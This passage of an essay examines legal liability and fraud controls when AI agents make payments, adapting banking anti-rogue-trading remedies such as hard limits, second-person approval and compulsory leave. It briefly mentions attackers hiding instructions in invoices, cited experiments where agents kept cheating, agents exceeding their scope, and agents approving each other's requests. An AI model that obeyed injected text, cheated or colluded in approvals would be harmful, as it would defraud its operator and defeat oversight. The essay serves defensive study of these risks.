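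Convicting the company of a crime is harder. English law traditionally requires that somebody senior enough to count as the company's "controlling mind and will" had a guilty mind, which, as Krook notes, leaves out junior staff. In 2023 Parliament widened this for economic crimes to cover senior managers acting within their authority, but the manager of one department might not be senior enough.

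### "The AI did it by itself"

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. In its analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the case as an example of an attempted defence, and it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with a similar one.

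The committee was considering a bill to rule out this defence. The governor signed it in October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, says in her statement *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) that this applies to civil defendants.

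Two business groups had feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. According to the California Legislature (2025), a late amendment addressed this by clarifying which defences and evidence remain. Plaintiffs still have to prove their whole case, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that others were at fault.

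If a client in California sued the manager, the defence that the agent acted by itself would therefore fail. The manager could still argue that they had asked only for the small invoices and that the agent had never ignored a limit before. A good lawyer would have chosen this second argument even without the law, so the law may change little in a well-argued case.

Prosecutors in a criminal trial usually have to prove intent. A manager who says the agent acted alone is therefore denying part of the offence, and the court has to hear the evidence.

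Few courts have ruled on the defence that an AI agent carried out the act. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* links to a commentary on a 7 May 2026 decision by a federal court in New York. In the commentary's title, the firm warns that "The Devil Made Me Do It" is not a defence.

### When nobody can identify the user

Even when the law is clear, prosecutors need someone to charge. Krook imagines a user who commits a crime through an agent while hiding behind a shell company, or who runs an open model that needs no account. Without the user's instructions, prosecutors can't tell whether the agent exceeded them. They would also struggle to prosecute the model's developer, who could say that the user must have bypassed its safeguards. The only people they can find may be those the agent hired, such as somebody who rented a van without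 knowing why, and Krook warns that this could tempt the police to pursue them.

Krook sets out five scenarios with four parties in each: the user, the agent, the developer and the hired workers. Only one of the 20 results is clear liability, for a user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the party isn't liable. Five of those nine results are for the agent itself, which the law doesn't treat as a person, so the gap in liability is smaller than it looks. The count also doesn't show how often each scenario would happen.

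The same problem can arise inside the company. If the records show only that one of twelve managers was behind the payment, a court can't properly convict any of them. A robbed client might still win a civil case, because showing that one of the company's employees did it may be enough. The company would then bear the cost of its poor records, and the manager responsible would escape liability.

### Extra duties at financial firms

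Financial firms have duties that most employers don't. *Artificial Insider*, a 2026 law journal note by Manabat, examines what would happen if an AI agent at a US firm traded on inside information. An agent can't go to prison or feel ashamed, so the threat of punishment has to deter the people around it. Brokers must already supervise their trading and maintain reasonable procedures for doing so, including for AI systems. Directors of companies registered in Delaware must also have some way of monitoring known risks, although shareholders rarely win lawsuits over failures to do this.

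Manabat recommends that firms adopt a written policy on AI and insider trading, which regulators could use against employees who direct an agent improperly. In an earlier case, *SEC v. Panuwat*, a court relied on a company's insider trading policy as evidence that an employee had a duty not to trade. Similarly, a written rule that payment limits also apply to payments made through agents could be evidence of the manager's duty to stay within his or her own limit. The manager would then find it much harder to claim that the agent's £50,000 limit was the one that applied.

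Manabat knew of no real case in which an AI had traded on inside information against its instructions, but there is a real case of a person misusing trading software. In January 2025, the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a researcher had altered the firm's live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The regulator blamed weak controls over automated systems, so the firm had to answer for changes that one employee made.

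### Should operators pay without proof of fault?

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable without proof of intent or carelessness. Krook would apply it to users for risks that are common knowledge, and to developers for risks to society as a whole. Others would keep a test of fault. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects negligence to become a leading basis for claims, with courts asking whether a company took reasonable care, for example in choosing its AI vendor.

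The best argument for strict liability is that a client who has to prove fault depends largely on the operator's records, so an operator that keeps few logs is harder to sue. If the operator has to pay regardless of fault, missing logs no longer protect it. It also has a reason to find out which employee gave the instruction, so that it can try to recover the money. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI and Liability*, add that a company would be liable for a mistake made by its human staff, so excusing it when an AI makes the same mistake would reward it for replacing staff with AI.

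The best argument against strict liability is that it can punish people for events that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. A small firm might buy a reputable agent, test it and cap its payments, but still lose money when an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice using a trick nobody has seen before. The firm would owe as much for this loss as one that had tested nothing. That is unfair, even if careful firms would have fewer losses overall, and it is worse if the penalty is criminal. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent.

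Krook looks for a compromise in Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable without fault. For other animals, the keeper is strictly liable only if they knew of the particular animal's dangerous traits. An agent with a record of ignoring limits would resemble a dog known to bite. But, as Krook admits, this brings back the question of what the user could have foreseen, and it wouldn't cover an agent that misbehaves for the first time.

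The objection is persuasive against convicting the manager but much weaker against making the company compensate a client. Somebody has to bear the loss, even if nobody could have foreseen it. The client had even less control over the agent than the company did, and the company can buy insurance or lower the agent's limit. Holding individual employees strictly liable would be a mistake, because it would treat a manager who typed an extra zero like one who meant to steal.

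A company that has paid its client may try to recover the £40,000 from the manager, but it would still need to prove who gave the instruction. If the company had ignored earlier warnings, a court could reduce what the manager owed, as the Versailles court did for Kerviel.

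## Which banking remedies carry over to AI agents

A company would rather stop the £40,000 payment than argue in court about who should bear the loss. After Kerviel's losses came to light in 2008, regulators drew up lists of checks that might have stopped him. The FSA (2008) spoke to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London and published its advice that March in its newsletter, Market Watch 25. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) followed in 2010 with guidelines based on 17 principles. Malta adopted the guidelines through the MFSA's *Principles for the Management of Operational Risk in Market-Related Activities* (2011). *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), from an industry body called the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), covers similar material.

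These texts assume that the trader being monitored is human. Each remedy in them works only under certain conditions, which may not hold for an AI agent.

### Independent confirmation

Asking the other party to confirm a trade exposes an invented entry only if that party receives the request before the trader cancels the entry and replies to someone other than the trader. Kerviel and Adoboli both used late settlement dates to delay the request.

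CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) describes a quicker check that banks suggested to the European supervisors. While the full paperwork is pending, a bank can ask the other party just to affirm that the trade exists. CEBS accepted this, and also accepted that banks often use other controls for trades between their own desks. Adoboli's one-sided "internal" trades were of this kind, and UBS's other controls didn't stop him.

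A company can confirm an agent's payment to a supplier about as well as a bank can confirm a trade, because the supplier is outside the company and knows what it received. Somebody in the finance department has to ask the supplier, using contact details that the manager can't edit, and the reply has to be stored where neither the manager nor the agent can alter it.

However, the contractor may have an agent answering its emails, and that agent might agree with whatever the question contains. So it is safer to ask "What did we pay you in March?" than "Did we pay you £40,000 for maintenance?"

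The contractor also can't confirm who asked for the payment. The payment system could send a notice directly to the person whose login was used to give the instruction. An honest manager would then learn within hours that a colleague had used their login, though a dishonest manager who gave the instruction would ignore the notice.

### Reviewing cancelled and late entries

In Market Watch 25, the FSA asked firms whether they properly analysed cancelled and amended trades with a large effect on profit or loss, according to Mondaq's *Rogue trading tips to tighten up your systems and controls*. The FSA returned to the subject in Market Watch 29, which Katten's *London Update* (2008) dates to 30 October. Risk.net's *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls* reported that firms had by then identified possible gaps in their handling of cancelled and corrected trades, in access to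 computer systems and in making traders take leave.

Reviewing cancelled entries works if honest cancellations are few enough to check and each can be traced to a person. Agents make many more honest cancellations than clerks do, but most of those entries probably last only minutes, whereas a false entry has to last until somebody reads a figure that includes it. A company could therefore focus on entries that were counted in a budget or risk report and then cancelled before any money arrived. If agents cancelled 3,000 entries in a month and reports had counted 60 of them, a reviewer could check those 60 in five hours, at five minutes each.

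Late entries are easier to find. The bank's statement and the company's ledger both record times, so the company can list every payment that appeared in the ledger more than a day after the money left.

Banks had difficulty tracing entries to a person long before AI agents existed. They told CEBS that their systems linked transactions to books or portfolios rather than to individual traders. CEBS replied that banks should be able to trace suspicious transactions to an appropriate level, such as the trader, the book or the product. FMSB is stricter and wants firms to record accurately who is responsible for each trade. It also wants them, where practicable, to combine warning signs about each trader from different departments. Nobody did this with the 74 alerts about Kerviel. A company can combine warning signs about agents' actions by person only if its records name who instructed the agent.

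### Hard limits before execution

A limit that a system enforces in advance doesn't depend on anyone reading a report. FMSB distinguishes a hard block, which prevents an action, from a soft block, which pauses it until the person who started it chooses to continue. FMSB doesn't count a soft block as a control, even if that person must first tell someone in their own business unit.

An accident at Citigroup illustrates the difference between blocking an order and warning about it. In May 2022, a London trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The order also set off 711 warnings, which the trader could dismiss without reading them all. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024.

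In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made hard blocks compulsory for brokers through its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. Some brokers had let customers' programs send orders straight to an exchange without any check. Under the rule, a broker must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders of abnormal price or size, judged singly or over a short period. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, so a customer can't loosen them.

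This rule suits agents well, since it already deals with software that acts faster than people can check. But a limit works only if someone has connected it to a control that enforces it. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The resulting positions went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the SEC found that Knight hadn't linked the limit to any automatic control.

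A limit also has to measure the right quantity. Kerviel's manager checked his net position, which false trades could reduce to zero. The European principles therefore call for strict control of nominal value, which is the full size of the trades before any offsetting. Banks objected that they couldn't monitor such limits for each trader, and CEBS deleted its reference to single traders.

Payments are simpler than derivatives, so a payment system can apply each person's limit if the order carries a signed delegation. The system also has to total a manager's payments across all their agents, or eight payments of £5,000 would get through. With a monthly cap of £10,000 on each manager's payments to each contractor, the system would reject the third payment.

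The manager must not be able to change these figures. FMSB warns firms about combinations of access that let people increase their own authority. If the manager or the agent can edit the register of limits, they can override the hard block by raising a limit.

### Approval by a second person

A company asks for a second signature so that one dishonest person can't act alone. The approver has to be independent of the person asking, know enough to refuse, and give the approval personally. An AI agent's approval prompt usually goes to the person who gave the instruction, so the approver isn't independent.

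Agents also make it harder to know who has approved something. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) argues that approval proves a person's consent only if it comes through a channel the agent cannot use.

For payments above a manager's limit, the company could send the request to somebody in finance, who would see the amount, the payee and the manager's own words, and would answer on a separate device. It should reserve this for large or unusual payments, because people who review hundreds of requests approve many without checking them properly. If 20 of the company's 20,000 daily actions needed approval, at five minutes each, the reviews would take 100 minutes a day.

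An agent could help the approver prepare the review, but a person should still make the decision. If a second agent approved the first agent's request, anyone who could influence both agents could control both the request and the approval. Two people who agree to cheat can defeat the arrangement with or without agents.

### Compulsory leave

Someone who hides a loss through fraud usually has to keep covering it up, and a colleague who took over Kerviel's desk might have received the questions he normally answered. *Encourage holidays to avoid Soc Gen repeat*, in Professional Adviser, reports that the FSA thought continuous holidays would help firms discover such activity while a trader was away and might also deter it.

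Absence from the office isn't enough, though. The Ludwig report on Allfirst found that Rusnak could trade from home and on holiday through a portable version of his Bloomberg terminal, so his holidays didn't interrupt the fraud. Kerviel told French investigators that he had taken only four days off in 2007, and that his managers should have recognised this as a warning sign.

Two-week holidays were common in London by then. One head of credit trading told eFinancialCareers (2008) that they had been "standard practice for ages". Gareth Hughes, head of human resources at Royal Bank of Canada in London, said every bank he had worked for had a similar rule, but that it mattered how well the bank enforced it.

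When banks told CEBS that compulsory leave might conflict with national laws, it proposed a "desk holiday" instead. The trader loses access to the front-office systems for two weeks without having to take leave. This would have been a better test of Rusnak than time away from the office, because it would have removed his access.

A supervisor's holiday can leave a trading desk unwatched. According to the FSA, UBS's internal auditors found in June 2010 no effective procedure for handing over a desk supervisor's duties during leave. A bank that requires its traders to take leave also needs someone to cover for their supervisors.

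#### When the person leaves and the agent keeps running

Suppose a manager hides some overspending behind a false refund and schedules an AI agent to cancel the refund each month and enter a new one. The agent will do this even when the manager is on holiday. The holiday may also give the manager an excuse, since a payment made while they are on a plane looks more like the agent's own doing.

The company could suspend the manager's access to the agent. This would stop new instructions, but the agent would still run its scheduled jobs and use what the manager had put in its memory. If the company stopped the agent entirely, suppliers might go unpaid.

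The company could instead hand the manager's agent to a colleague. The colleague could keep the suppliers paid and might notice an odd task, but might also just let the agent run. The records could then link the colleague to jobs the manager had set up.

Combining the two would work better. The company would suspend the manager's access, pause every standing instruction the manager had created and give the colleague a list of them. The colleague would restart, under their own name, the ones that made sense and ask about the others. Nobody would renew the false refund, so it would fall due and the finance department would ask where the money was.

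A false entry for a refund due in 30 days can stay hidden through a 14-day break without any attention from the manager. The break therefore has to include the day finance checks refunds, or last longer than a false entry typically does. A company can impose a break from the agent at short notice, because the manager can carry on with the rest of their job. This leaves the manager less time to hide false entries than a trader who books a holiday months ahead.

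Requiring staff to take leave does little to expose a fraud that needs no ongoing concealment. If a manager makes one improper payment and never has to explain the spending, a colleague who takes over for two weeks may find nothing wrong.

#### Replacing the agent or clearing its memory

McCallum's proposal to clear an agent's memory or replace the agent is somewhat like making the agent itself take leave. It is meant to stop "evolved behaviors" from building up. Vaid's experiments give the proposal some support, because a fresh agent that took over with only the first agent's notes was much less likely to continue cheating. Clearing the memory could also remove an instruction planted by an outsider.

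Replacing the agent has a smaller benefit against a dishonest employee. A manager who had falsely told the old agent that a contractor had standing approval would have to repeat the lie to the new one, so the lie would appear in the log a second time.

But the agent's memory is also evidence, and a manager who could order a reset could erase what they had told the agent. The company should copy the memory before each reset, store the copy where the manager can't change it, and have somebody else choose the reset date. McCallum recommends limits and human checks as well as resets, and the limits and checks would do more to stop a dishonest manager.

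### Named senior managers

At Barings, two senior traders each thought the other was supervising Leeson. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is meant to prevent this kind of confusion. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but it must show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

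A senior manager at a bank can be held personally responsible for failing to oversee an outside supplier. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. He hadn't done enough to make sure the bank managed the supplier responsible for moving its customers to a new computer system, and the move had gone badly wrong. A senior manager responsible for AI agents would therefore be unwise to rely on the vendor's assurances.

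Holding a named person responsible works if that person can find out what is happening and has the power to stop it. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is to give each one a named owner. The owner shouldn't be the person who instructs the agent most, because the manager in the payment example would then be supervising themselves. Identifying who ordered a payment still requires records, and naming an owner gives someone a personal reason to keep them.

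It is less clear what a regulator would expect the owner to do. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (Investment Week, 2026), Rundle, a law firm partner, argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. He thinks the examples of good practice from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over the FSA's supervision of firms' conduct in 2013, reveal little about what it expects. Companies outside finance can also name an owner, but no regulator will hold that person accountable.

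### Clawback of pay

Banks hold back part of some employees' bonuses for several years so that they can cancel that part if the profits turn out to be false. They can also demand the return of bonuses already paid, which is called clawback. After Adoboli's arrest, UBS clawed back bonuses and withheld half the deferred pay of the employees involved, more than £34 million in total. This was roughly 2% of the loss, so clawback is mainly useful as a deterrent.

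FMSB wants unauthorised trading to have the same consequences whether it makes or loses money. This probably wouldn't have deterred Leeson or Kerviel once they had large losses or false profits to hide, since exposure would have ended their careers anyway. It might do more to make supervisors question a desk that has broken its limit instead of congratulating it, as Adoboli's supervisor did.

Penalties can also make people hide problems. Banks warned CEBS that linking pay to operational risk could discourage staff from reporting such risks, and CEBS replied that banks could offset this with other controls.

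Taking back bonuses cannot penalise an AI agent, which is not paid, or a manager on a fixed salary. A manager who has received a bonus can keep it until the company proves who gave the instruction.

| Does it carry over? | Remedy | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Independent confirmation | Finance asks the contractor what it received, without going through the manager or the agent |
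| Yes | Hard limits before execution | The payment system applies the instructing person's own limit and adds up their payments |
| Yes, mainly in finance | Named senior managers | Each agent has a named owner who isn't its main user |
| With changes | Review of cancelled and late entries | Reviewers concentrate on cancelled entries that a report had counted, grouped by person |
| With changes | Approval by a second person | Somebody in another department approves large payments through a channel the agent can't use |
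| With changes | Compulsory leave | The person loses access, and a colleague restarts their standing instructions one by one |
| No | Clawback of pay | An agent has nothing to give back |

### Did the remedies work in banks?

Nobody can count the frauds that these remedies prevented, so most of the evidence comes from the frauds they failed to stop. UBS is the most discouraging case because the bank had already studied the Kerviel affair and the FSA's advice.

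In a July 2008 review, UBS's risk staff concluded that the bank couldn't prevent unauthorised trading entirely, but they found no weakness that somebody could exploit systematically over a long period. Adoboli began concealing trades five months later. The staff had identified unhelpful reports on cancelled trades, poor information for supervisors and a weak culture of challenging traders. They had also suggested a separate review of the ETF business, where Adoboli worked, because of its complexity. The FSA saw the findings and was satisfied with the bank's plans.

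The follow-up in December 2010 said that communication and training had dealt with the culture problem. The idea of an ETF review was dropped because internal auditors had recently covered the desk. UBS discovered the $2.3 billion loss nine months later.

The people responsible for these checks were relying on one another. The risk staff counted on the auditors, who could close some issues without testing the remedy. The desk's results should also have prompted questions. Its net revenue was $9 million in 2010, but $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million by the second. Revenue grew several times faster than the desk's risk limits. Some increase was expected after a reorganisation, but neither the desk's managers nor the product controllers asked for a detailed explanation.

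A smaller case suggests that the problem continued. In November 2024, the FCA fined Macquarie Bank's London branch £13 million. Travis Klein, a trader on its metals desk, had recorded more than 400 fictitious trades, undetected, between June 2020 and February 2022 to hide his losses. Unwinding them cost the bank about $57.8 million. The bank already knew about some of the weaknesses he exploited, and the Senior Managers Regime was in force throughout. The loss was far smaller than at UBS, but that could be because Klein traded on a smaller scale, not because the bank's controls limited the damage.

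FMSB finished its guidance in October 2025. Alison Higgins, a Standard Chartered executive who led the work, said that firms commonly had many parts of a framework but few covered them all thoroughly (Lambert, 2025, *FMSB Issues Good Practice Statement on Unauthorised Trading*).

The banks' experience suggests testing the remedies by trying to get past them. FMSB proposes that firms consider simulating unauthorised trades. But some banks had told CEBS that testing with fictitious deals could create significant risks, and CEBS said it didn't expect them to run such tests regularly.

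Testing is easier with an agent, because the company can copy the agent and the payment system and, every week, ask the copy to pay £40,000. But a copy might not show that a report was going to the wrong supervisor, as happened at UBS, so the company would also need to send an occasional test alert through the real system and see who responded.

### Rules for agents in finance in 2026

Few binding rules for financial firms are written specifically for AI agents. On 17 April 2026, the three main US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

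Under the guidance, a bank's own risk management should still guide its controls on tools outside the scope, according to a sentence quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026). The blogger quintona, in *Agent Risk Management*, expects examiners to ask what standard a bank set for its agents, how it tested them and whether they met it.

US brokers have firmer obligations. The market access rule applies to their orders whether a person or a program generates them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, says in *GenAI* that its existing rules apply to AI, including the duty to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. It suggests that firms consider logging prompts and outputs, tracking what agents do and restricting their actions. FINRA's separate overview, *Types of AI Agents* (2026), creates no new requirements.

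FINRA warns that agents may exceed "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". In the payment example, the user exceeds their own authority and the agent follows the instruction. A firm that took the warning literally could compare the agent's acts with the user's request and find nothing wrong. The firm also has to check that the request is within the user's limit.

In Britain, the FCA published its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. It reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investments.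 The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits to protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026). Limits that protect customers won't necessarily stop an employee from misusing an agent.

Singapore has a framework specifically for AI agents, but it is voluntary and covers every industry. According to quintona, it describes an agent by how much it can decide for itself and what it is allowed to do. It also advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them, because nobody can foresee every risk.

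### The £40,000 payment with the remedies in place

Suppose the company adopts the remedies that carry over, and the manager again tells the agent to pay the contractor £40,000. The payment system checks the manager's signed delegation, which allows payments of up to £5,000, and rejects the order. The manager then asks for eight payments of £5,000. The first two go through, the monthly cap blocks the third, and the finance department gets an alert naming the manager.

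The manager asks for an exception and claims that a director has agreed. An employee in finance sees the request on a separate device and phones the director, who knows nothing about it. The contractor has received £10,000, but the company has stopped the other £30,000 and has a record of the manager's false claim.

If the manager enters a false refund to hide the £10,000, finance can ask the contractor what it owes. If nobody asks, someone may still discover the refund when the manager next loses access to the agent for a few weeks.

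A more patient manager could still get away with it by paying a friend's company £4,900 a month for work that never happens. The payments would stay below both limits and add up to £58,800 in a year, and the friend would confirm every one. To discover the fraud, somebody would have to check whether the work had been done.

The remedies also fail if the employee in finance is part of the scheme, or if an administrator secretly raises the manager's limit. They can't show what the manager meant by a vague instruction, and an agent on the manager's own computer may be outside all of the company's controls.

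Banking remedies are harder still to apply to acts that don't involve money. If the manager has the agent send the company's customer list to a competitor, there is no amount to compare with a limit, and the manager has no false entry to maintain. The competitor has good reason to keep quiet. The company could require a second person to approve any large transfer of customer data, but it would have to decide in advance which data to protect and what counts as large.
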